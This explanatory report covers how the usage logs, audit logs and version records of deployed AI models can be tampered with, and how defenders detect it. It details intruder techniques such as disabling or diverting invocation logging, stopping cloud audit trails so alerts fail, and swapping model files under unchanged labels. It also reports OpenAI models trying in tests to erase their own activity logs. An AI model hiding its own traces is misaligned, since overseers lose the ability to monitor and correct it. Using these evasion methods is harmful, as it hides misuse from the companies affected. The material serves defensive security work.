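# Tampering with the Logs and Version Records of Deployed AI Models

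## What is recorded about a deployed AI model

Organisations that run AI models keep logs of how people use them and records of which model is running at any moment. Security teams search these records for misuse. Auditors check them against the rules the organisation has to follow. After an incident, investigators use them to work out what happened and who was responsible. Tampering with the records means removing, changing or inventing entries so that anyone who relies on them reaches a false conclusion. An outsider who has broken into the organisation's systems or an employee with access may do this.

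### Deployments and versions

A deployment is a model that people can use, together with the software, settings and filters around it. The core of a deployment is the model's weights, usually billions of numbers that the developer sets by training the model. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the weights to compute a probability for each possible next token.

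The answer a user receives depends on more than the model's weights. The operator usually puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before every conversation. The operator may also load an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model to one task. Filters block some requests and answers. The serving code, the program that runs the model, picks each token according to settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. Many deployments also fetch documents for the model to read, or let it use tools such as a search engine. An operator who deletes one line of the system prompt or switches off a filter can change the model's behaviour a great deal without altering the weights.

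A model version is one exact combination of weights, system prompt, filters and settings that the operator serves under one label. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the example of an imagined bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To find out why, the bank needs to know which fine-tuned model was live in that channel at that time, which prompt templates and settings were active, and which users the staged rollout had reached. It also needs to know who approved the release and whether anyone applied an emergency fix afterwards. According to the paper, many organisations have this information scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

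### An example deployment

Suppose a company runs a customer-support assistant using an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights. The company has downloaded the model and runs it on its own servers with GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing for AI models. The assistant receives 50 requests a second, or 4.32 million a day. The applications that call it use the alias "production", a movable label that points to one version at a time, instead of a specific version number. On 3 March 2026, the company's engineers move the alias from version 6 to version 7. From then on, the same request reaches the new version, provided the alias points where the engineers believe it does.

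Four kinds of record describe this deployment: an invocation log, a control-plane log, the version metadata in a model registry, and side records such as bills and GPU measurements. The sample entries below have invented values, but their fields follow the documentation of widely used products.

### The invocation log

An invocation log is the record of individual requests to a model and its answers. The serving code or the application that calls the model writes one entry per request, and usually sends it to a log database or to bulk file storage. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, from an open-source project that standardises monitoring data, sets out common names for many of the fields. An entry from the support assistant could look like this:

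| Field | Sample value | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 2026-03-03, 14:05:22 UTC | When the request arrived |
| Request ID | r-81c4 | A unique label for this request |
| Caller | app-billing-help | The account whose credentials came with the request |
| Requested model | production | The name that the caller asked for |
| Responding model | support-assistant, version 7 | The name of the model that answered |
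| Temperature | 0.2 | How much chance entered the choice of tokens |
| Input and output tokens | 412 and 186 | The length of the prompt and of the answer |
| Finish reason | stop | Why the model stopped writing |
| Prompt and answer | full text, or empty | What the user and the model wrote |
| Tags | team: billing | Free labels that the caller may add |

The two model fields differ because an alias does not show which version it refers to. Both fields hold names, so an entry that lists "version 7" is accurate only if the software filled in the right name.

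Tags can also be unreliable. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, rents out models through a service named Bedrock. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, Bedrock fills in every field of an invocation entry except the request metadata, which the caller supplies. A caller can put any team name in a tag, so an investigator who wants to attribute a request should start from the account identity.

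The text of prompts and answers is the most useful part of the record for detecting misuse, but it is often absent. OpenTelemetry makes recording it opt-in and warns that it is likely to contain personal data. An operator who keeps the defaults gets names, settings and token counts but not the text. On Bedrock, all invocation logging is off until the customer turns it on, and the customer can send the log only to storage in the same account and region. Once turned on, logging covers only calls through one of the service's endpoints (the network addresses to which programs send requests). A call through another endpoint leaves no entry, even if nobody has tampered with the log.

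MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, catalogues attacks on AI systems and defences against them in *ATLAS* (2020). Its entry "AI Telemetry Logging" (AML.M0024) recommends logging the inputs and outputs of deployed models. For agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps with software tools, it also recommends logging the intermediate steps and decisions, the data the agent reads, the tools it uses, any installation commands, and the agent's identity. These records can reveal misuse that the final answer doesn't show, such as misuse involving a file the agent opened ten steps earlier.

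### The control-plane log

A control-plane log is the record of administrative actions, such as changing a setting or deploying a version. The management software writes it as it carries out each action. The example company manages its servers with Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running programs on many machines. All administrative requests go through one component, the API server, and that component writes the log. Kubernetes' *Auditing* lists the questions that the log should answer, among them what happened, when, who initiated it, on what and from where. The change of 3 March could leave this entry:

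| Field | Sample value | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 2026-03-03, 09:12:40 UTC | When the request reached the API server |
| User | ops-anna | The account that made the change |
| Source address | 10.0.4.17 | The machine from which the request came |
| Action | patch | A change to part of an existing object |
| Object | settings "assistant-config" | What the user changed |
| Stage | response complete | How far the server had got in handling the request |
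| Request body | new system prompt, or empty | The content of the change |

The last row may be empty, depending on the audit policy, a file in which administrators choose how much detail to log for each type of action. At the "metadata" level, the log records that ops-anna changed the assistant's settings, but not what she changed them to. The sample policy in the Kubernetes documentation applies this level to ordinary settings objects outside the system's own area. A company that copied the sample and kept its system prompt in such an object would have a list of changes to the prompt, but not the wording. If the administrators supply no policy file, Kubernetes logs no events.

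The API server can write the log to a file on its own disk or send it over the network to another system. When it sends the log over the network, it first collects events in a buffer, which holds 10,000 by default, and drops events when they arrive faster than it can send them. A separate counter tracks events dropped because of export errors, which helps an investigator tell an overloaded system from a deliberate deletion.

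Cloud providers tend to log more by default. CloudTrail, the control-plane log of AWS, is on from when a customer opens an account, and AWS's *Logging management events* lists setting up logging among the actions that CloudTrail records. Security staff use such logs to spot dangerous changes early. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* gives the example of a user who logs in from a new location and removes a model's guardrails (AWS's name for its filters). A companion monitoring product can flag this behavior automatically.

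CloudTrail also contains entries for most ordinary calls to a Bedrock model, with the caller's identity, network address and model name but no prompt. The same call can appear in both CloudTrail and the invocation log, so the two can be checked against each other. However, when the model streams its answer piece by piece, AWS adds a second CloudTrail event at the end with the token counts. Anyone who counts both events as requests will find about twice as many streamed calls in CloudTrail as in the invocation log and may wrongly suspect that entries were deleted.

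### Version metadata in the registry

A model registry is the database that lists an organisation's model versions and shows which one is in production. What it holds about each version is the version metadata. MLflow, a widely used open-source tool for managing models, gives each new version of a model the next number in sequence, links it to the training run that produced it, and lets people attach aliases and tags. The registry software fills in the number and the times, while engineers or their automated release tools add the rest. For version 7 the entry could read:

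| Field | Sample value | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name and version | support-assistant, 7 | Which model, and which version of it |
| Created | 2026-02-26, 16:30 UTC | When someone registered the version |
| Last updated | 2026-03-03, 09:10 UTC | When someone last changed this entry's metadata |
| User | ml-david | Who registered it |
| Source | storage folder "assistant/v7" | Where the model files are |
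| Run ID | run-5520 | The training or preparation run behind the files |
| Status | ready | Whether registration has finished |
| Tags | validation_status: approved | Labels, including the outcome of tests |
| Alias | production | The movable labels that point here |

An auditor can use this entry to check whether the company tested and approved a version before customers used it. An investigator can combine it with the invocation log to link a harmful answer to the files and approval for the version that produced it.

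The list of fields in MLflow's *Class ModelRegistry.ModelVersion* includes the location of the model files but no digest of their contents. Databricks' *Model Version*, which documents a commercial registry, lists no digest either. The location only identifies a folder, so the entry stays the same if someone replaces the files in it. A team can choose to store a digest in a tag, as the example company does. Databricks also records who last updated the version, but the entry doesn't list who updated it before, so the history of changes has to come from another log.

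### Bills, GPU measurements and other side records

Side records come from systems built for another purpose. A cloud provider meters use to charge for it, and the bill goes to the finance department, whose staff may have no connection with the people who run the model. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* describes an intruder who takes over a customer's cloud identity and sells access to Bedrock models at the customer's expense. If the intruder asks for a higher limit on requests per minute, CloudTrail records that too.

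The example company owns its servers, so it has GPU measurements instead of a per-token bill. Monitoring software on each server records how busy the chips are, how much memory they use and how much power they draw, typically every few seconds, and stores the readings in a separate database. If the average answer is 200 tokens long, the assistant produces about 10,000 tokens a second. If the invocation log had entries for only half of that while the GPUs were as busy as ever, the discrepancy would need an explanation.

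These measurements are too coarse to detect a hundred extra requests, which make up about 0.002% of a day's traffic and are smaller than its normal variation. Side records can reveal large-scale theft of computing time, but they contain no prompts and can seldom show what one user did.

### Digests and digital signatures

Most methods for protecting these records rely on two cryptographic tools. One is the hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length, called a digest. The proof-of-concept software of Ojewale and colleagues uses SHA-256, a common hash function whose digests are 256 bits long, usually written as 64 characters. The SHA-256 digest of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the digest of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. The two words differ by a single bit in the standard encoding, but their digests have no visible resemblance. Finding a different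 input with the same digest by trying inputs one after another would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

When a company approves a version of a model, it can record a digest of the weights file in a registry and later compare it with a digest of the file on the server. If the digests match, the files are identical. This digest covers only the weights, so the system prompt, filters and settings need digests too. The comparison is weak evidence if one person can replace both the file and the digest in the registry.

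Digital signatures help with that last problem. A signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a linked public key, which anyone may have. The signer computes the digest of a statement and combines it with the private key to get the signature. Anyone can then check the signature with the public key. Small numbers are enough to illustrate RSA, one of the oldest signature methods. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the digest of the statement is 4.

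- To sign, the signer raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, and takes the remainder after division by 33. The signature is 16.
- To check, the reader raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, and again takes the remainder after division by 33. The result is 4, which matches the digest.

If someone edits the statement so that its digest becomes 5, the check still gives 4, and the mismatch exposes the edit. With numbers this small, anyone can work out the private key, because 33 is easy to factor into 3 and 11. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, whose factors are far harder to find.

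Suppose the signed statement reads "version 7 passed its safety tests on 27 February". A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly these words, but not that they are true. The signer may have lied, or believed a false test report. The signer could also have written any date, since the date is part of the statement. A thief who copies the private key can make signatures that pass every check.

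### Why someone would want the records changed

A person who uses a stolen account to run a model mostly wants to keep the access. Log entries with a strange network address or a burst of night-time requests lead the company to the account, which it then shuts off. The prompts may also reveal what the person was after. MITRE points out that logging alone can discourage intruders who want to stay undetected. Those who are not discouraged prefer systems without logging. AWS observes that intruders do not commonly switch on invocation logging where a customer had not yet set up generative AI. Without that logging, the customer has no record of the text of their requests.

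Insiders may care more about the other records. An engineer who turned off a filter for a friend has to worry about the control-plane log, which lists the account name with the change. If an assistant harms a customer, a manager may wish the registry showed an approval from before the release, particularly where the law requires the company to keep such records. Someone with a grudge could add entries under a colleague's name.

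Tampering is harder because the records overlap. Deleting a request from the invocation log leaves the GPU measurements intact and, on a service such as Bedrock, also leaves the CloudTrail entry and the charge on the bill. Somebody who wants to hide a night of heavy misuse completely has to alter several records. Different programs write these records, and in a well-run company no single account can change them all.

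## Who can alter the records and what they can do to them

What someone can falsify in these records depends on which accounts they control and whose work they can direct. If an approval in the registry turns out to be false, investigators can therefore start with the accounts that could write to the approval field.

### Six positions

The table below is for a company that runs some models on its own servers and others through Bedrock. The company separates duties, so the account that calls the model cannot change its settings, and the finance department receives the bills directly. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request to identify the account making it.

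| Position | Invocation log | Control-plane log | Version metadata | Side records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thief with a stolen API key | Adds entries under the victim's name and chooses the tags; cannot remove any | Adds entries by making calls; cannot remove any | No access | Drives up the bill and the GPU load; cannot edit the figures |
| Intruder with administrator rights | Can switch it off, divert it, and delete or edit stored entries | Can stop or delete the company's copy, but not a copy that the cloud provider keeps | Can edit every field | Can edit GPU measurements, but not the provider's bill |
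| Supplier of compromised software | Can falsify whatever the software writes or forwards | Access only if the software manages servers or holds administrator credentials | Access only if the software is the registry or a release tool | Access only if the software does the monitoring |
| Insider engineer | Can change what the serving code logs | Adds entries by working; needs rights over the log storage to edit them | Can edit tags and aliases, and often more | Can often edit GPU measurements, but not the bill |
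| The operator's leadership | Can order staff to change it | Can order changes to the company's copy | Can order changes | Can order changes to internal figures, but not to the provider's invoices |
| AI agent inside the deployment | Adds its own text; further access depends on its tools and credentials | Adds entries if it takes administrative actions | Access only if its account can write to the registry | Uses computing time; seldom has access to the figures |

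Thieves with an API key are in the weakest position to alter records, though some gain more access. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), which summarises an investigation by Google's threat researchers, describes an attacker who exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, a gateway program that passes requests on to AI models, to turn ordinary access keys into administrator credentials. Gateways also attract thieves because they store keys for the models behind them. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, Amazon warned that attackers' AI agents spent about a month from 3 October 2026 collecting keys from web-exposed programs such as LiteLLM. If a gateway also writes the invocation log, anyone who controls the gateway can decide what the entries contain.

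Compromised logging software is hard to catch by inspecting the log, because the entries it writes are false from the start and there is no correct earlier copy to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, list supply-chain compromise among the ways nation states could get into AI systems. They discuss secret changes to the models, but a supplier whose code runs inside the serving software could also falsify log entries.

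Banerjee and Aarne also single out executives, who can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. They worry about a leader planting a hidden loyalty in a model, but a manager could use the same powers to get an approval backdated in the registry. Leaders have much less control over records held by outsiders, such as the cloud provider's invoices.

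An AI agent can change its log files if it can run commands on the machine that stores them and its account has permission to write to them. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that its models had sometimes tried, without success, to erase or modify their own activity logs in internal tests, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026). A sensible precaution is to have a separate account write the log and deny the agent's account permission to write to it.

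### Five forms of tampering

Take request r-81c4 from the sample log, which app-billing-help sent and version 7 answered.

| Form | Meaning | What could happen to r-81c4 | Likely trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suppression | Someone switches logging off or diverts it to a place the company doesn't watch | The company's log has no entry for it or for any later request | A settings change in the control-plane log; new entries stop |
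| Omission | An entry that should exist is missing | Someone deletes this entry alone | Other records still contain the request |
| Rewrite | Someone changes an entry | "Version 7" becomes "version 6" | The number of entries stays the same; an earlier copy or digest differs |
| Fabrication | Someone invents an entry | The entry describes a request that nobody sent | No computing time or charge matches it |
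| Misattribution | An entry about a real request points to the wrong person | A thief sent it with the credentials of app-billing-help | The network address, hour or client software doesn't fit the account |

Suppression affects everything after the change, including the company's legitimate traffic. The support assistant's log normally gains 50 entries a second, so a sudden stop is easy to notice. In an account that nobody normally uses for AI, however, an empty invocation log looks normal. Help Net Security reports that in several incidents the victim's AI services had been off until the intruders turned them on. Deleting r-81c4 alone, by contrast, removes one of that day's 4.32 million entries, too small a change to notice in a daily total.

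An intruder can cause actions to be attributed to the wrong person without write access to the stored log. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026), from the cloud-security company Sysdig, describes an intrusion into a company's AWS account on 28 November 2025. A single intruder acted through 19 identities (14 temporary sessions and five user accounts) and used a tool that changed the network address with each request. Four of the user accounts already belonged to the company, so their log entries carry names that its staff would recognise. Each entry correctly records the credentials used, but an investigator who assumed that the named account holder made the request would question the wrong people.

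Other intruders create accounts under new names. Google's researchers found a backdoor account that its creator had disguised as an internal billing tool. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes their description of an intruder who repeatedly created and deleted short-lived service accounts to get around usage limits. Usage totals for each account will then show many small users instead of one large one.

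An engineer can falsify registry entries in the same ways, by deleting a failed test result, changing the date of an approval, or adding an approval tag for a review that never took place.

### Missing and changed entries with innocent causes

A missing entry is an omission only if the operator's rules at the time required the log to contain it. Those rules set what to record, in how much detail and how long to keep it. Several ordinary situations look like tampering until someone checks the rules.

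A log may be missing because nobody ever switched it on. In the November 2025 intrusion, the intruder checked the invocation-logging setting, found it off, and then ran nine models, including Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1. The company has no log of the prompts, but nobody tampered with one. If the intruder had switched logging off first, the log for that period would have been just as empty. The control-plane log can distinguish the two cases because it records an event when someone turns the setting on or removes it.

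The evidence of a removal can expire, because CloudTrail's default event history covers only the last 90 days, according to AWS. A customer who wants a longer record has to set up a trail, which is a continuing copy of the events. An event of 3 March 2026 would drop out of the default history around 1 June. If the company has no trail, an investigator who arrives in July and finds no removal event can't tell from the history whether one occurred in March.

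Deleting entries when their retention period ends is routine, because the rule applies to every entry of the same age. But if someone shortens the period after an incident, the same rule destroys evidence. AWS notes that customers can use organisation-wide policies to restrict the rules that delete stored files automatically.

Some operators save storage by logging only a random sample of requests. If the support assistant kept 1%, it would store about 43,200 entries a day, and the absence of r-81c4 would not prove tampering. An intruder who sent 100 requests would have a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of leaving no entry, while one who sent 61,000 would leave around 610 entries.

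Sampling also makes small deletions hard to detect. Even with constant traffic, the number of entries in the sample varies from day to day, with a standard deviation of √(4,320,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 207. A shortfall of 100 entries is therefore within normal variation, but a shortfall of 1,000 is nearly five standard deviations and needs an explanation.

An operator can use digests, rather than chance, to select which requests to log. For example, the software could keep every request whose ID has a digest in the lowest 1% of possible values. Anyone with a list of the IDs can then work out which entries should exist. The server has to assign the IDs, because callers who chose their own could influence which requests the log keeps.

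Redaction deliberately changes entries, as when a filter replaces customers' phone numbers with the word "removed". This isn't tampering if the operator set the rule in advance, applies it to all entries and marks where text is missing. An engineer who runs the same filter on only one embarrassing conversation is tampering, even if the filter marks the missing text.

A software fault can also make a log misleading without an attacker. *Bedrock Slip* (Brucato, 2024) describes a change in how CloudTrail recorded certain failed calls to Bedrock models. Sysdig's last event with the correct error code dates from 8 July 2024. After that, calls that failed because of invalid settings appeared in the log without an error code, exactly like successful ones. Sysdig noticed on 16 July and told AWS the next day, and AWS reported on 9 August that it had fixed the problem.

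For about a month, an investigator could have mistaken a series of failed calls for real use of a model. Thieves often make calls that fail in this way when they test stolen credentials. Sysdig had published a detection rule that looked for this error code, but the rule could not detect these calls while the code was missing. Security teams also tend to exclude failed calls from other alerts to reduce noise, and they could not do so during that time.

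Brucato also describes calls that leave no CloudTrail event by design. If AWS's client software finds certain invalid settings in a request, it rejects the request on the user's machine, so nothing reaches AWS. A thief can't use this to test credentials secretly, because the software rejects the request before anything verifies the caller's identity.

### Stolen access to models on Bedrock

In 2024 Sysdig gave the name LLMjacking to the practice of using stolen credentials to run language models at the victim's expense. Its researchers estimated the possible cost from the prices and limits for Claude 2 at the time. An account could process 500,000 tokens a minute in each region, at an average of $0.016 per thousand tokens. Over a full day in four regions, that gives:

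500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080

Losses have since exceeded this estimate. Help Net Security reports that in 2026, a supplier of one resale service used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, leaving the victim with a bill of nearly a million dollars. The service charged its subscribers about $60 a month. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that victims may learn of the theft late because many providers bill periodically.

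The thieves whom Sysdig first described ran a script that tested credentials for ten AI services and, where possible, looked up the logging settings. An open-source program that thieves use to share stolen access rejects, by default, any AWS key with prompt logging switched on. So logging may protect an account from some thieves, even if nobody reads the log.

Researchers also see a skewed sample of what thieves do, because the prompts they can read come from people who didn't check whether logging was on or didn't care. Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* reports that none of the security company's affected clients had invocation logging on, so its researchers set up a decoy AWS account with logging and left a key for it in a public code repository in June 2024. People tried to use the key within minutes. In August, the log captured more than 75,000 successful calls over two days, almost all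 of them for a sexual role-play service. Someone who wanted to hide a more serious crime would have had more reason to check for logging first.

Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reports that some intruders deleted the logging configuration rather than avoiding accounts with logging. Bedrock then stopped sending prompts and answers to the victim's storage.

CloudTrail recorded the deletion because the intruder had to send AWS an administrative request to remove the configuration, and CloudTrail logs such requests separately from the invocation log. The configuration determines where Bedrock delivers prompts and answers, so deleting it has no effect on CloudTrail. The event Sysdig published shows the network address and client software, and a full CloudTrail entry also gives the account and time. CloudTrail also recorded later calls to models, including the model's name but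 not the text of prompts or answers.

A defender who finds these events can establish when logging stopped, whose credentials the intruder used, and how many calls each model then received. If the company's own applications used the same account, the defender must also separate their calls from the intruder's, for instance by network address. The defender still won't know what the intruder asked, so the company may be unable to tell whether the prompts contained its customers' data or whether the intruder used the model to prepare another attack.

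### Alerts on changes to logging settings

Because the removal leaves a CloudTrail event, security teams can set up an automatic alert for it. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* (2026), a detection rule from a maker of search and security software, raises an alert when someone deletes or overwrites the logging configuration. Overwriting it can divert the log while logging still appears to be on. Bedrock accepts only storage in the same account and region, so the new destination would be a part of the victim's own account that the intruder controls or the security team doesn't watch. Elastic advises treating any data sent there as exposed, since a diverted log may contain legitimate users' prompts.

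Splunk's *AWS Bedrock Delete Model Invocation Logging Configuration*, a rule from another security vendor, covers only deletion, so diverting the logs would not trigger it. The rule is also off by default. Splunk's description warns that such a deletion could let attackers use models without leaving traces. That warning is too strong, because Sysdig found later calls in CloudTrail.

Elastic's rule runs every five minutes. Splunk's runs once an hour and searches the period from 70 to 10 minutes earlier, so it can take up to 70 minutes to find an event. The million-dollar theft cost roughly $2,000 a minute. At that rate, a five-minute delay would cost about $10,000 and a 70-minute delay about $140,000, before anyone reads the alert.

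Both vendors warn of false positives, because administrators have legitimate reasons to change these settings, such as moving logs to new storage or cleaning up unused resources. Neither gives a false-alarm rate. Suppose a company has 400 cloud accounts, each with one legitimate change a year, and suffers one intrusion a year in which someone removes logging. Only one alert in 401 would be real. If the company automatically matched 95% of the legitimate changes to an approved change request, 20 false alerts would remain, and one alert in 21 would be real.

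Splunk suggests keeping a list of administrators whose changes are expected. This reduces false alarms, but an intruder who takes over a listed account would not trigger the alert. Matching each change to an approved request is safer because the intruder would also need a plausible request for that change.

Elastic rates the severity of the event "high", while Palo Alto Networks' *AWS Bedrock model invocation logging deletion* rates it "low". A single deletion is weak evidence. Elastic recommends checking what else the same account did, particularly whether it looked up the logging settings beforehand or called models afterward.

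Some related events are less likely to have an innocent explanation. Detection.FYI's *AWS Bedrock API Key Used for Destructive or Anti-Recovery Action* describes a rule that raises an alert if someone uses a key intended only for calling models to disable logging or delete a guardrail, even if the attempt fails. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* covers the use of a long-term access key to list the available models and then call one within 15 minutes. It uses only CloudTrail data, so losing the invocation log doesn't affect it.

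To prevent tampering, Elastic recommends letting only a few administrative roles change the logging configuration. AWS also offers service control policies, which limit what anyone in an organisation's member accounts can do. These policies can stop even an account's own administrators from changing the logging configuration. In the November 2025 intrusion, the intruder gained administrator rights over a member account in under ten minutes but failed to get into the management account, from which companies control these policies.

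### When the intruder also controls the control-plane log

All of these alerts depend on the control-plane log. MITRE's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026) describes intruders who, given sufficient permissions, disable or weaken CloudTrail logging before going further. If an intruder stops the company's trail before removing invocation logging, a detection system that reads the trail receives no record of the removal and raises no alert, just as if nothing had happened.

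MITRE recommends alerts for events that stop, delete or modify logging services, with attention to what privileged users were doing at the time. Such an event may be the last one to reach the detection system. A company can also detect an interruption in logging by performing a harmless administrative action every few minutes and raising an alarm if the event for that action doesn't arrive.

On AWS, the 90-day event history keeps recording even if someone stops the trail, and customers can read it but not edit it. It should therefore still show for 90 days that someone stopped the trail or removed invocation logging.

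The example company has no such fallback for the models on its own servers. If its Kubernetes audit log is a file on the API server's disk, anyone with full control of that machine can edit the file, change the audit policy or stop the logging. The company then depends on whatever copies it has sent to systems the intruder doesn't control.

An intruder can also exploit the logs without altering them. In the November 2025 case, the intruder used a new administrator account to collect CloudTrail events and other logs. Someone who reads these can learn how the company normally works and what its security team can see.

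### How MITRE ATT&CK classifies log tampering

Security teams often describe intrusions using ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods. Since April 2026, it has listed switching off or altering a cloud log as T1685.002, "Disable or Modify Cloud Log". This entry belongs to the technique "Disable or Modify Tools", under the tactic "Defense Impairment", which MITRE defines as breaking security mechanisms so that defenders cannot see or trust what is happening.

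MITRE's category covers cloud services in general. One of its examples is APT29, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence, which disabled auditing on selected Microsoft 365 accounts before stealing their email. Splunk and Palo Alto Networks both use the same category for the removal of Bedrock's invocation logging.

None of the subcategories under "Disable or Modify Tools" is specific to AI. They cover disabling, modifying or clearing various system logs and faking a security tool's display, but none specifically covers inventing log entries. The same tactic includes a technique named "Modify Registry", which refers to the Windows settings database, not model registries.

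Older material uses different numbers. Elastic's rule for Bedrock logging, last updated in June 2026, still lists the event as T1562.008, under "Defense Evasion". A search of past alerts or reports for this kind of tampering needs to include both numbers.

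## Version labels that do not match the model being served

A complete log can still mislead an investigator if it records the wrong model version. Every entry in the support assistant's invocation log since 3 March reads "version 7", but that label is correct only if the servers had loaded the files, prompt and filters that the company approved as version 7.

### Names and digests

A name, such as "production", "version 7" or a folder path, is a label that its owner can attach to any files and later move to others. A digest is computed from the files themselves, so nobody can reassign it.

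Deployments mostly identify models by name because names are easy to read and reuse. At the example company, "production" points to version 7, the entry for version 7 points to the folder "assistant/v7", and the server loads whatever files are in that folder. Anyone who can change one of these links can change which model is served, while the application still requests "production".

Commercial products work in a similar way. NVIDIA, the largest maker of GPUs, also sells ready-made packages for running models. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, each package uses a profile with a 64-character ID, and a file inside the package links the profile to a tag in NVIDIA's online catalogue. One sample tag, "bf16-tool-calling-fix", suggests why the version exists but doesn't specify exactly what it contains. The profile ID is as long as a SHA-256 digest, but it is used to select a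 profile, so it can't be assumed to be a digest of the weights.

### How a label and a model come apart

The table shows four changes to the support assistant. In each case, the registry entry afterwards reads "version 7, approved, production".

| Change | Do the weights in use match the approved digest? | Where a trace may remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone points "production" at version 5 for a night, then back at version 7 | Not during that night | The registry's request log; the responding-model field in the invocation log |
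| Someone replaces the files in the folder for version 7 | No | The storage system's access log; a digest kept elsewhere |
| Someone changes the test result from "failed" to "approved" | There is no genuine approval to compare with | The original output of the test software; the registry's request log |
| Someone edits the system prompt or a filter but keeps the version number | Yes | The control-plane log, if it records the content of changes |

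If someone points a version alias at different weights overnight and restores the correct files by morning, a digest of the served weights exposes the switch only if it is computed that night. A digest can't expose an edited test result or a new prompt, because neither changes the weights.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend protecting test results with signed records of each saved copy of a model that include its training data sources, settings and evaluation results. Anyone who later changed "failed" to "approved" would invalidate the signature, but the signer could still have entered a false result originally.

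All four changes can also happen by accident or in a hurry. An engineer who fixes a faulty prompt and forgets to raise the version number leaves the same registry entry as one who wanted to hide the edit. To tell them apart, an investigator needs other evidence, such as a message to colleagues about the fix.

### Overwritten model files in MLflow

In May 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) added a flaw in MLflow to its public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. An MLflow server keeps the registry and can also handle uploads of model files, accepting large files in parts. NIST's *CVE-2026-2651 Detail* (2026) reports that the server did not check whether users uploading in parts had permission to write to the particular files. One user could therefore overwrite another's model, and if the victim then loaded it, the attacker's code could run on the victim's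 machine.

An attacker can overwrite a model's files without changing its registry entry. Version 7 would have kept its number, run ID and "approved" tag. The digest that the example company keeps in a tag would still have described the original files, because the flaw, as NIST describes it, gave access to files but not to tags. The company would have discovered the replacement only by computing a new digest and finding that it differed from the stored one.

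NIST links to a published demonstration of the flaw but reports no actual attack, so the case does not prove concealment. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody used the flaw, because a victim who never compared digests would have had little reason to notice. An operator who ran an affected server can compare its model files with copies or digests from an earlier date.

The entry is also somewhat unclear about which servers were affected. It lists versions up to and including 3.10.1.dev0 as vulnerable, but 3.10.0 as the fixed version. By the usual numbering convention, 3.10.1.dev0 is a development build that comes after 3.10.0, so 3.10.0 counts as both vulnerable and fixed. An operator who runs 3.10.0 would do best to install a later release.

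### Abandoned names on model hubs

A model's name can also pass to a new owner. Hugging Face, the most widely used site for sharing models, identifies each model by its author's account name and a model name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, a Unit 42 investigation, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found that when an author deleted an account, its name became available again. Someone else could register it and upload a different model under the old model name, which other people's software could then download.

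Victims may get a warning, depending on how the original author left. If the author just deleted the account, downloads fail with a "not found" error until the stranger takes over the name, and those failures remain in the victim's logs. If the author first transferred the model to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so downloads still work. Once a stranger registers the old name, the redirect stops and victims receive the stranger's model without any interruption.

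Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both offered models whose authors' accounts no longer existed on Hugging Face. For each service, they registered one abandoned account name and uploaded a model containing code that successfully gave them access to the machine running it. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models with missing authors and blocks their deployment.

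These were demonstrations, and the researchers removed their code afterwards, so there was no concealment to prove. The demonstrations do show that a name is a poor record of which model is being served, because a company whose registry listed only the author and model name would have the same entry before and after the switch.

Saraf and Balassiano recommend requesting a model by a specific commit, which is one saved state of its files. The software that manages the files computes the commit's ID from their contents, so the ID works much like a digest. If the original files disappear, a request for that commit should fail instead of fetching a stranger's model. For sensitive uses, the researchers also suggest keeping a checked copy of the model in the company's own storage. They advise searching code for old model names, including in default settings and comments, where people tend to overlook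 them.

### Changes to Grok's system prompt in 2025

Three incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, involved the instructions given to its chatbot Grok rather than model files. Grok also replies to posts on the social network X. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) counts system prompts as safeguards because they give the model high-priority instructions to enforce its refusal policy. An unrecorded edit to a system prompt can therefore remove a safeguard.

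Because xAI let users read Grok's system prompt, they noticed a new instruction in February 2025 to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and said the company had reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, quotes a deleted post in which Babuschkin added that the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation.

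On 14 May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other subjects. VentureBeat reproduced xAI's statement on the cause. Someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning and had circumvented the company's review process. xAI announced three remedies:

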